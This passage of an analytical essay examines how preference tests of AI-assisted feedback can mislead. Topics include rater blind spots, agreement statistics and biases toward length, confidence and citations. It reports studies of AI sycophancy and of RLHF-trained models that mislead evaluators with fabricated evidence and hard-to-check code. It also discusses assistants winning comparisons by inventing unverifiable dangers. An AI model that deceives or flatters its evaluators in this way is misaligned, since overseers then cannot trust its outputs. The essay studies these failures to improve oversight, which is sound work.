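The differences between the randomized groups were much smaller. Authors' replies averaged 855 words to reviewers in the advice group and 807 to those in the control group. Reviewers' answers averaged 116 words in the advice group and 110 in the control group. During this discussion, 31.7% of reviewers who had received advice changed a score, compared with 30.6% of those who had not. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the advice group and 30.8% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

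Because the groups were assigned randomly, the longer replies are good evidence that the advice changed something. Thakkar and colleagues plausibly take them as a sign of greater engagement, but authors might also write more when a review demands more work, whether or not the demands are reasonable.

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used an AI feedback tool in a live review process, and they report both opportunities and tensions. Surveys and interviews are useful for finding out why reviewers ignore advice, but they can't replace a blind comparison, since people may enjoy using a tool that doesn't improve their reviews.

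### AI drafts of radiology reports

In medicine, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) describes Flamingo-CXR, a model that drafts a report from a single chest X-ray. Sixteen certified radiologists in India evaluated its drafts for 554 cases, some from a hospital in the United States and some from a hospital group in India. The work later appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*.

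A radiologist produced each assisted report by marking any passages of the draft they disagreed with and writing replacements. Two radiologists then compared the corrected draft with the patient's original report, which another radiologist had written. They could prefer either report or call them equal. They didn't know which was which, and nobody judged a case they had corrected.

At least one of the two radiologists thought the assisted report was as good or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones. This counting rule is much more lenient than the one behind CriticGPT's 60.4%. If each radiologist chose by tossing a coin, at least one would pick the assisted report 75% of the time, which is more than the American figure.

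The American figure of 66% is compatible with most individual judgements favouring the unassisted report. In the remaining 34% of cases, both radiologists preferred the unassisted report. If they judged independently, each would have preferred it √0.34, or 58%, of the time. If they tended to agree with each other, as one would expect, that share would be lower.

The rule makes a large difference to the study's results for uncorrected drafts. Across all the American cases, radiologists rated the AI's draft as good or better 43% of the time. The figure is above 60% if only one of two radiologists has to give that rating.

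It is more informative to compare corrected and uncorrected drafts under the same rule. For the cases in the assisted test, uncorrected drafts scored 63% in India and 54% in the United States, so the corrections added 17 and 12 points. In the CriticGPT study, a person's edits did not raise the win rate. The difference may be partly because Tanno and colleagues included only cases where a radiologist had changed something in the draft, which are the cases where human correction can help most. The gain also measures how much the radiologist improves the AI's draft, but a developer deciding whether to give raters an assistant wants to know whether it would improve their feedback.

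The unassisted reports in this comparison came from different radiologists doing their normal clinical work, so any difference in skill, style or time pressure gets mixed up with the effect of the AI. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a design that avoids this. Three radiologists each reported on the same 50 X-rays with and without AI help, in a balanced order. The drawback is that a radiologist may remember a scan from the first reading.

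Tanno and colleagues also had radiologists count errors, which gives a partial check on the preferences. For abnormal American cases, they found 0.41 errors per AI draft and 0.13 per original report. For abnormal Indian cases, they found 0.12 per draft and 0.15 per original report. The uncorrected drafts also did better in the Indian preference test than in the American one, so the error counts are consistent with the preferences. The two measures are not independent, though, since the same group of radiologists supplied both.

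When editing the reports, a few radiologists replaced a whole sentence with a single word such as "Cardiomegaly", meaning an enlarged heart. The researchers describe the results as clinically more correct but unnatural to read, and suggest this as one reason why the assisted reports were not preferred more often.

The second raters could look at the X-ray, so they had more information than the two researchers who compared ICLR reviews. But they saw only the current frontal image, while the radiologists who wrote the original reports had also seen the patient's history and earlier scans. The original reports sometimes referred to these, for example by comparing a finding with the previous X-ray. Raters could mark such a reference as an incorrect finding during the error count because they had no earlier scan to check it against. An original report could also lose the preference test because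 it contained a true statement that the rater couldn't confirm.

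## What a win rate proves when raters share blind spots

A radiologist may prefer the worse of two reports because of tiredness, or because the better report refers to an earlier scan that the radiologist can't see. Tired raters make mistakes on different cases, but a missing scan misleads every rater who compares those two reports, and in the same direction. These two kinds of error have very different effects on what a win rate proves.

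### Independent mistakes

Let q be the share of items on which assisted feedback is truly better than unassisted feedback, and let r be the chance that a second rater picks the better one. Assume that no two pieces of feedback are exactly equal. Assisted feedback wins when it is better and the rater sees this, or when it is worse and the rater gets it wrong. The win rate is therefore

w = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.5 + (2r − 1)(q − 0.5)

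If assisted feedback is better on 70% of items (q = 0.7) and raters are right 75% of the time (r = 0.75), the win rate w is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. The raters' mistakes have halved the distance from 50%, from 20 points to 10. At r = 0.5 the raters are guessing at random, and w is 50% whatever the value of q. As long as r is above 0.5 and the same on every item, w stays on the same side of 50% as q, so rater errors can hide an advantage but can't reverse it.

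Under the formula, the win rate can't exceed r even if assisted feedback is better every time. So if independent mistakes were the only problem, raters would have to be right at least 60.4% of the time to produce CriticGPT's 60.4% win rate.

If r is not the same on every item, assisted feedback can win most comparisons even though it is worse on most items. Suppose it is better on only 40% of items, usually because it points out an extra, obvious bug, and 90% of raters see this. On the other 60% it is worse, usually because it makes a false claim that takes a while to check. Only 60% of raters notice the false claim, and the other 40% prefer the assisted feedback. The win rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, which is again 60%.

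More raters would help here, because a majority of them tends to be right on every item. If nine raters judge each pair and the tester counts only the majority's choice, the win rate falls to 56%. With 25 raters it falls to 49%, and it approaches the true 40% as more raters are added. Averaging all the individual votes would leave the win rate at 60%.

### A shared blind spot can reverse the result

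Suppose 100 answers have one flaw each. Second raters can recognise 60 of the flaws but not the other 40, even when a critique describes them.

| | 60 visible flaws | 40 hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted raters catch | 80%, or 48 | 10%, or 4 |
| Unassisted raters catch | 50%, or 30 | 30%, or 12 |

Assisted raters might catch fewer hidden flaws if they spend their time checking the assistant's comments instead of reading the answer for themselves.

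If the two sides catch flaws independently, the assisted side alone catches a visible flaw in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of cases. The unassisted side alone catches it in 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The other 50% are ties, each counted as half a win, so the assisted win rate on visible flaws is 65%. On hidden flaws, second raters see no difference, so every comparison is a tie and the win rate is 50%. The overall win rate is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50%, or 59%.

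Whether assistance has improved the feedback depends on how much the hidden flaws matter. If all flaws matter equally, assisted feedback is ahead by 52 to 42 and the preference test gave the right result. If a hidden flaw matters five times as much as a visible one, assisted feedback is worth 48 + 5 × 4, or 68, and unassisted feedback is worth 30 + 5 × 12, or 90. Unassisted feedback is better whenever a hidden flaw matters more than 2.25 times as much as a visible one, which isn't an extreme ratio for a flaw such as a security hole compared with a clumsy error message.

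The win rate is 59% at each of these ratios. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval around 59% but would not help the tester determine which side is better.

### Why more raters do not help

Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes from raters who make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has variance v and any two raters' errors have correlation c. The average error of n raters then has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)c). An average over m independent raters would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

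m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Nine raters with c = 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent raters. Adding more raters never raises this effective number above 1/c, which is about 3.3 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. The paper also roughly estimates that ten human annotators count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the data set, which corresponds to a c of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

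The human estimate leaves out the kind of blind spot that matters for a preference test. Kohli took the majority label of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. People's errors could be much more strongly correlated if measured against the truth.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) stresses that the effective number of raters describes how much the average error varies and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Suppose each of nine second raters is right 90% of the time on 60% of items and 20% of the time on the other 40%, where a misleading feature fools most people. Each rater is then right 62% of the time. The error correlation is about 0.5, so the nine raters count as 1.8, which might suggest a small improvement on one. But their majority is right only 61% of the time, because it is almost always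 right on the first group of items and almost always wrong on the second. If the raters had the same individual accuracy but independent errors, their majority would be right 77% of the time.

A low average correlation (c) between judges' errors does not prove that a panel's majority verdict is reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes are concentrated in a smaller group of AI judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

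Majority voting needs voters who are better than chance and whose errors aren't highly correlated, according to a summary of research on crowds in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). When voters are worse than chance on an item, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote is right 27% of the time with nine voters and 15% of the time with 25.

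This happens with real experts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel got it right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

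### Agreement and accuracy

Testers often report how much their second raters agree, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong. Two raters who make independent mistakes agree 62.5% of the time if each is right on 75% of items, and also if each is right on only 25%.

A shared blind spot can even raise agreement, making a panel look more reliable without making it more accurate. The raters in the 90%-and-20% example agree with each other 76% of the time, while raters with the same 62% accuracy and independent errors would agree only 53% of the time. *Estimating System Accuracy Using Fallible Expert Ratings* makes the more general point that kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, has an unclear relationship to the probability that the agreed labels are correct.

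Even unanimous agreement among raters is weaker evidence than one would expect. Kohli's nine AI judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Several statistical methods aim to estimate raters' accuracy from their answers alone. The best known comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each rater errs. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters with low estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

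The method works only under the strong assumption that, among items with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more or less likely. *Snorkel* (2017) notes that the classical model also assumes each rater is equally likely to be correct on every item with the same true answer, so it doesn't account for some of those items being harder than others.

A simple version with three raters, A, B and C, shows what the assumption does. Each rater has a single accuracy, p_A, p_B or p_C, and each question has two possible answers. If errors are independent, A and B agree with probability p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a quantity m_AB that factors neatly:

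m_AB = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs, so the tester can solve for each accuracy using only the agreement rates:

(2p_A − 1)² = m_AB × m_AC / m_BC

If every pair agrees 58% of the time, each m is 0.16, and each rater's estimated accuracy is 70%. (A square root can also be negative, which would give 30%. The tester has to assume that the raters are better than chance.)

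Now let A and B share the blind spot from before, so that each is right 90% of the time on 60% of items and 20% of the time on the rest. C has no blind spot and is right 70% of the time on every item. A and B agree 76.4% of the time, while C agrees with each of them 54.8% of the time. The equations estimate accuracy at 86% for A and B and 57% for C, but the true figures are 62% and 70%. The tester would give the least weight to the best rater and would get no warning, because the estimates reproduce the observed agreement rates exactly.

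Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. Observers whose errors were linked looked more accurate than they were, and independent observers in the same group looked less accurate than they were. Torrance calls the independence assumption "dubious" for a reason that applies equally to feedback. Patients near the borderline between healthy and ill are likely to fool several clinicians in the same way, especially those with similar training.

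In some cases, researchers could also compare such estimates with the truth. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates that asked about bad grades in three differently worded questions. According to the university's records, 26.2% of those who had received a D or F denied it on the first question. The estimate based only on the survey answers was 2.1%. Presumably many of the people who concealed a bad grade on one question also concealed it on the others, and the calculation treated their consistent answers as true.

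Another of Spencer's examples involves three hearing tests on 666 people. The first test wrongly flagged 40.1% of people without a hearing impairment, but the estimate without a gold standard was 12.9%. Spencer explains that such estimates tend to be too low because the calculation is done without the true answers, so it in effect constructs a version of the truth that makes the raters' mistakes as rare as possible.

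So in a preference test, a tester can't estimate the size of a blind spot from the second raters' votes alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and identify shared mistakes. That would work if somebody could supply trustworthy answers for the flaws that ordinary raters miss.

### Asking raters what other raters will say

If a few second raters see a flaw that most miss, a method from Prelec and colleagues can give them more influence. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

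Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, so it wins even though it has fewer votes.

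Suppose a second group of ten raters compares two critiques of a program. Seven prefer critique A and expect 10% of raters to choose critique B. Three know about an obscure security problem that only B mentions. They choose B and expect 20% of raters to do the same. The average prediction for B is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%. B wins because it gets 30% of the votes, which is more than predicted.

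Across 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia, where most predictions of the vote were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information beyond the vote itself.

Later results were weaker. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on predictions of sports results and elections. For American football, it was right 51.4% of the time across all participants, compared with 53.9% for the majority. Among participants who had done well on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 59% for the majority. It also slightly outperformed the majority among people who knew a lot about politics or basketball. Predicting a match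 is quite different from judging a critique, but the results suggest the rule needs raters with relevant knowledge.

Prelec and colleagues prove that, with ideal respondents, the rule selects the best answer given the respondents' evidence. They acknowledge that it can be wrong when that evidence is incomplete or misleading. So the rule can identify a flaw that three raters in ten recognise, but it misses a flaw that nobody recognises, because that flaw produces no surprising votes.

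The rule could also pick the wrong winner. If the three raters were wrong about the security problem but knew that few others shared their belief, the votes and predictions would stay the same and B would still win. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that respondents all reason correctly from the same background knowledge, but contractors may not.

### Checking a flaw is easier than finding it

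In the invented case with 40 hidden flaws, second raters fail to recognise a hidden flaw even when a critique describes it. A defender of preference tests can reasonably object to that assumption. Leike's principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it applies most clearly when a critique names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug. The second rater reads both critiques, so they start with every pointer from either side. On this view, most blind spots are flaws that people miss on their own but recognise once someone points them out.

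This is the best argument for the test, but the invented numbers show its limits. Suppose second raters can confirm any flaw that a critique describes. Only the assisted side catches a hidden flaw 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7), and only the unassisted side catches it 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). The assisted win rate on hidden flaws drops from 50% to 40%, and the overall win rate drops from 59% to 55%. Even with this checking, the overall rate stays above 50% because each comparison counts the same, however serious the flaw.

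Letting second raters check every claim does help when the hidden flaws are numerous. With 30 visible and 70 hidden flaws, and the same catch rates, unassisted raters find 36 flaws and assisted raters find only 31. Second raters who can't recognise hidden flaws would prefer the assisted side 54.5% of the time. If they could check every claim, they would prefer it 47.5% of the time, correctly favouring the unassisted side.

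The argument applies to critiques much more than to bare labels, which don't direct the second rater to any line or input.

Even with critiques, the argument is weak on omissions. One failing input is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has no others. Leike concedes that a person who can verify every bug an assistant reports might still not find all the problems. In the original example, both sides miss 6 of the visible flaws and about 25 of the hidden ones. Calling these comparisons ties is fair, since neither critique is better, but the tester can't tell them from ties in which both sides caught the flaw. A preference test can't show whether the winning feedback is good enough to train on.

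The reference flaws in the CriticGPT study don't fill this gap, because the set used for the 60.4% figure excludes bugs that earlier contractors had overlooked. The figure is good evidence about flaws like the 60 visible ones but provides very little evidence about the 40 hidden ones.

The argument fails altogether for claims that the second rater can't check. Suppose a critique warns that a program loses data once in every thousand times that two users save at the same moment. A rater who runs the program 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing it fail. Leike said in answer to a question during his 2023 talk that proving a bug may take a test case so complicated that people need another assistant to check it. Sometimes more effort doesn't help at all because, as Casper and colleagues point out, people can't give informative feedback if what they see leaves out relevant facts. This was the case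 for the radiologists who marked true references to earlier scans as errors.

The win rate can depend on how raters treat claims they can't check. In the original example, it is 59% if they ignore descriptions of hidden flaws. It rises to 63% if they treat these descriptions as false alarms and prefer whichever critique lacks them, because unassisted raters then lose comparisons when they correctly describe hidden flaws. If raters believe every claim, the win rate is 55%, the same as if they could check the claims, but only because this example has no false ones. An assistant could win comparisons judged by raters who believe every claim by inventing dangers that nobody can rule out.

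A tester can limit the effect of shared blind spots by letting second raters answer "I could not check this" and counting those comparisons separately. In the version with 70 hidden flaws, about 24 of the 100 comparisons depend on a hidden flaw that only one side caught. Counting them all as wins for the unassisted side gives an assisted win rate of 43%, and counting them all as wins for the assisted side gives 66%. That range includes 50%, so the tester would know that the unchecked claims could change which side wins.

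## Experiments on what sways raters besides correctness

People tend to rate a text more highly if it is confident, long, agreeable or full of citations, even when it is no more correct. Such a bias distorts a preference test only if one side has more of the feature raters favor. For example, if second raters like long critiques but assisted and unassisted critiques are equally long, length gives neither side an advantage.

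A common statistical model of preferences makes this precise:

log odds that assisted feedback wins = a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

Each d is how much more of some feature the assisted feedback has than the unassisted feedback, and the matching b is how strongly raters reward that feature. The term a is the advantage assisted feedback would have if the two matched on every listed feature. Researchers have estimated b mostly for chatbot answers, and d depends on the assistant.

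Much of this research dates from before 2025 and used models that developers have since replaced. I expect its findings about people to last longer than its findings about models.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of five language models. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to answer authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and gave how-to advice. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

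| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive ones.

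The researchers' sample had about 60 outputs for each of five versions of the instructions, so the difference between their 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they acknowledge that their ratings may not be strictly unbiased.

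AI help probably makes feedback sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Contractors who leave an assistant's comments unchanged will also keep its tone.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a language model's version of it and rated which one stated the claim more confidently. The researchers randomised the positions and didn't tell participants that a model had written one of the versions. A tester could use the same design to compare how confident assisted and unassisted critiques of the same bug sound.

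Replacing human second raters with a model doesn't solve the problem. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed confident and hedged versions of 126 papers. The two versions received significantly different scores, and the difference stayed large under three other neutral wordings of the instructions.

### Length

In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, conference reviews scored higher when padded with text that added nothing new. Raters favour length less strongly in ordinary preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that people comparing answers to open-ended questions chose the longer one 55.7% of the time.

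This modest preference for longer answers had a large effect on training. When the researchers trained a model with a reward model based on these comparisons, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward-model score came from better scores among answers of similar length. AI judges standing in for people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, and they preferred answers from a model rewarded only for approaching a target length to the original model's 56% of the time.

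But the AI judges rewarded more than length. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original model and picked the longest, it won only 48% of the time. These longest answers averaged 141 tokens. The model trained only on length did better with shorter answers, which averaged 118 tokens.

Length and quality often can't be separated after the fact. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the researchers generated outputs at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons that people judged. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but they may have been responding to its length rather than its quality. The researchers then had annotators judge the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but they say even this doesn't isolate length bias from substantive quality, presumably because lengthening an output also changes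 its content.

How much AI help lengthens feedback depends on the assistant. Machine critiques in CriticGPT's training data were more than twice as long as human ones, so length could well have affected the test of CriticGPT. The AI advice to ICLR reviewers lengthened reviews by only about 14 words on average, so any length bias there should be much smaller.

### Agreement with the reader

Raters may also prefer a text because it agrees with someone's opinion, which can teach models sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by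 more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed three preference data sets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This further weakens the case that validation sways raters independently of correctness, because raters are right to reward a chatbot for agreeing with a correct statement.

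Sharma and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception and a paragraph explaining why it was wrong, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest group, the model that Anthropic used to score answers when training Claude 2 preferred the false paragraph 45% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. The crowdworkers also weren't the people who supposedly held these beliefs, so the test measures how well people resist a good argument for something false, which is similar to what a second rater must do when reading a well-written false alarm.

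AI help can increase agreement if the assistant knows what the first rater thinks. Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when they said they disliked it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which seven families of models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

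Suppose a rater tells a chat assistant that a program looks fine, and the assistant agrees and drops a correct warning. A second rater who also thinks the program looks fine may then prefer the assisted feedback. This problem was less likely with CriticGPT because its comments were already in the form when the contractor began. To evaluate a chat assistant, a tester could have it write its critique before the rater gives an opinion.

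### Citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes on a public site where users compared two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the claims, were irrelevant to them or contradicted them.

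Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with log-odds coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. If two answers were otherwise equal, one extra unit of either kind, on the paper's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues point out that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations might also draw on more research or cover more of the question. But most users probably don't open every link, and they can't tell good citations from bad ones without checking them.

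An assistant that can search the web or quote documentation will probably add references to feedback, because it can find them much faster than a person can. An assistant that only reads the program may not add any. In a separate comparison of one model with and without web search, Miroyan and colleagues turned off citations to avoid biasing the votes. Doing the same with critiques would remove the references a second rater needs to check the claims. It would be better to check each reference beforehand and remove only those that don't support the critique's claims.

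### Belief about who wrote the text

A bias towards human authorship could lead raters to undervalue AI-assisted feedback. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style favoured texts labelled as human-written. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points, and shifted AI judges' choices by 34.3 points.

Second raters who recognise an assistant's wording might therefore mark it down, while its length or confident tone might win it votes. These biases could partly cancel out, and removing only one would then make the result less accurate. Literary style is a matter of taste, though, and people may care less about who found a bug than about who wrote a literary passage.

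### Training a model to win approval

An assistant may also learn to produce whatever raters reward, including features that no researcher has listed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval with correctness before and after training.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Several people with no time limit had already established which option was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

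The researchers used 250 questions for each task. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements, showed them each question only once and didn't tell them which version of the model had answered.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The researchers used this substitute for human judgement only in training. Human evaluators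 made the judgements behind all the results below, including those for programming.

| | Reading, rewarded for similar arguments | Reading, rewarded for general chatbot votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

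(The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved each time. In the first reading case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

We can also estimate which kinds of mistake increased. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in errors equals the extra wrong outputs approved plus the extra right outputs rejected, and the rise in approval equals the extra wrong outputs approved minus the extra right outputs rejected. For programming, errors rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so nearly all the new errors were wrong programs that evaluators approved. In the first reading case, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so about 10.8 points of the rise in errors came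 from approving more wrong answers and 4.8 from rejecting more right ones.

Wen and colleagues looked at how the trained models misled people. The reading models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage. Incorrect programs became more complicated, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on simple tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests.

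Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

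Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and their evaluators worked under tight time limits. Contractors in the CriticGPT study spent much longer on each critique, so I expect they would be harder to fool. Wen and colleagues also tested answers rather than critiques.

Their result still matters for testing assistants. Contractors' rankings of critiques helped train CriticGPT, and contractors also served as second raters. If they all liked some misleading feature, training would have made CriticGPT more likely to produce it, and that feature would have raised CriticGPT's score in the preference test. Second raters had a description of the known bug, which gave them some protection, but only against misleading claims about that bug. A tester can check for this problem by comparing successive versions of an assistant. If the win rate rises but the number of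 verified bugs per critique doesn't, the assistant may have become better only at pleasing raters.

Newer models may be considerably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had researched and practised beforehand. The researchers attribute the advantage largely to how much information the AI could provide quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human response speed and message length.

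These participants were discussing issues, not grading feedback, and persuasive claims can be true. But the result suggests that a length limit on critiques would also make an assistant less able to persuade second raters. The limit should also apply to the assistant's own comments, because the first rater reads them before deciding which to keep.

### Who the second raters are

Different raters can pick different winners. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators evaluated the top systems from a 2020 machine-translation competition in two language pairs. Their rankings differed substantially from those of the competition's crowdworkers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowdworkers.

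The translators differed from the crowdworkers in more than expertise. They marked specific errors according to a detailed scheme and could see the whole document. Sentence-by-sentence rating hides some errors, such as a name that the translator renders two different ways. The study shows that the choice of evaluation procedure can change the winner, but not how much of the change comes from expertise. To find that out, a tester would need to give experts and ordinary raters the same scheme and context.

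*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also warns that earlier research supporting the use of crowdworkers to rate translations had tested them on older, worse systems, so its conclusions might not apply once the remaining errors became subtler. Similarly, second raters who could reliably judge an assistant in 2024 may not be able to judge its successor.

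Experts don't always judge better, either. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of their comparisons, and the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The users had written the questions, so they sometimes knew what they wanted when the experts could only guess. Expertise should help more with a bug report, where the facts matter more than the user's intentions. But experts can still like confident or long critiques, and their training may give them the same blind spots.

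### How the form asks

The format of the test can also favour one side. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that evaluating models by rankings favoured models trained on rankings, while scoring each answer separately did not give them the same advantage. Contractors' rankings also helped to train CriticGPT, so a test based on comparisons may have suited it better than separate scoring would have.

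*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) found that irrelevant features swayed AI judges more when they compared two answers side by side than when they scored one answer at a time. The same may not be true of people, whose ratings are more consistent within one comparison. A tester can check whether the format matters by asking a second group of raters to score each critique alone. If assisted feedback wins the comparisons but doesn't score higher, the side-by-side format may be producing the win.

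Asking raters about specific errors may make them pay more attention to those errors. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched the reported errors more closely when raters had just checked for errors, an effect they call priming. I suspect the match was closer partly because the same person gave both answers. For the other group, the researchers compared overall scores with errors that different people had reported.

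Raters' judgement of one quality can also affect their answers about another, even when each has its own question. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with a response to a different request. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A rater who dislikes a critique for being long-winded might similarly mark more of the problems it raises as invented. In a test like CriticGPT's, that would make the separate scores for completeness and false alarms less distinct.

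### Correcting for style

One remedy is to compare only critiques of similar length. This removes most of the direct effect of length, but the critiques can still differ in tone and citations.

There may be few pairs of similar length to compare. Singhal and colleagues found little overlap in length between answers from before and after training in two of their three data sets. Narrowing the length gap may not help much either, because raters in *JudgmentBench* seemed to respond more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

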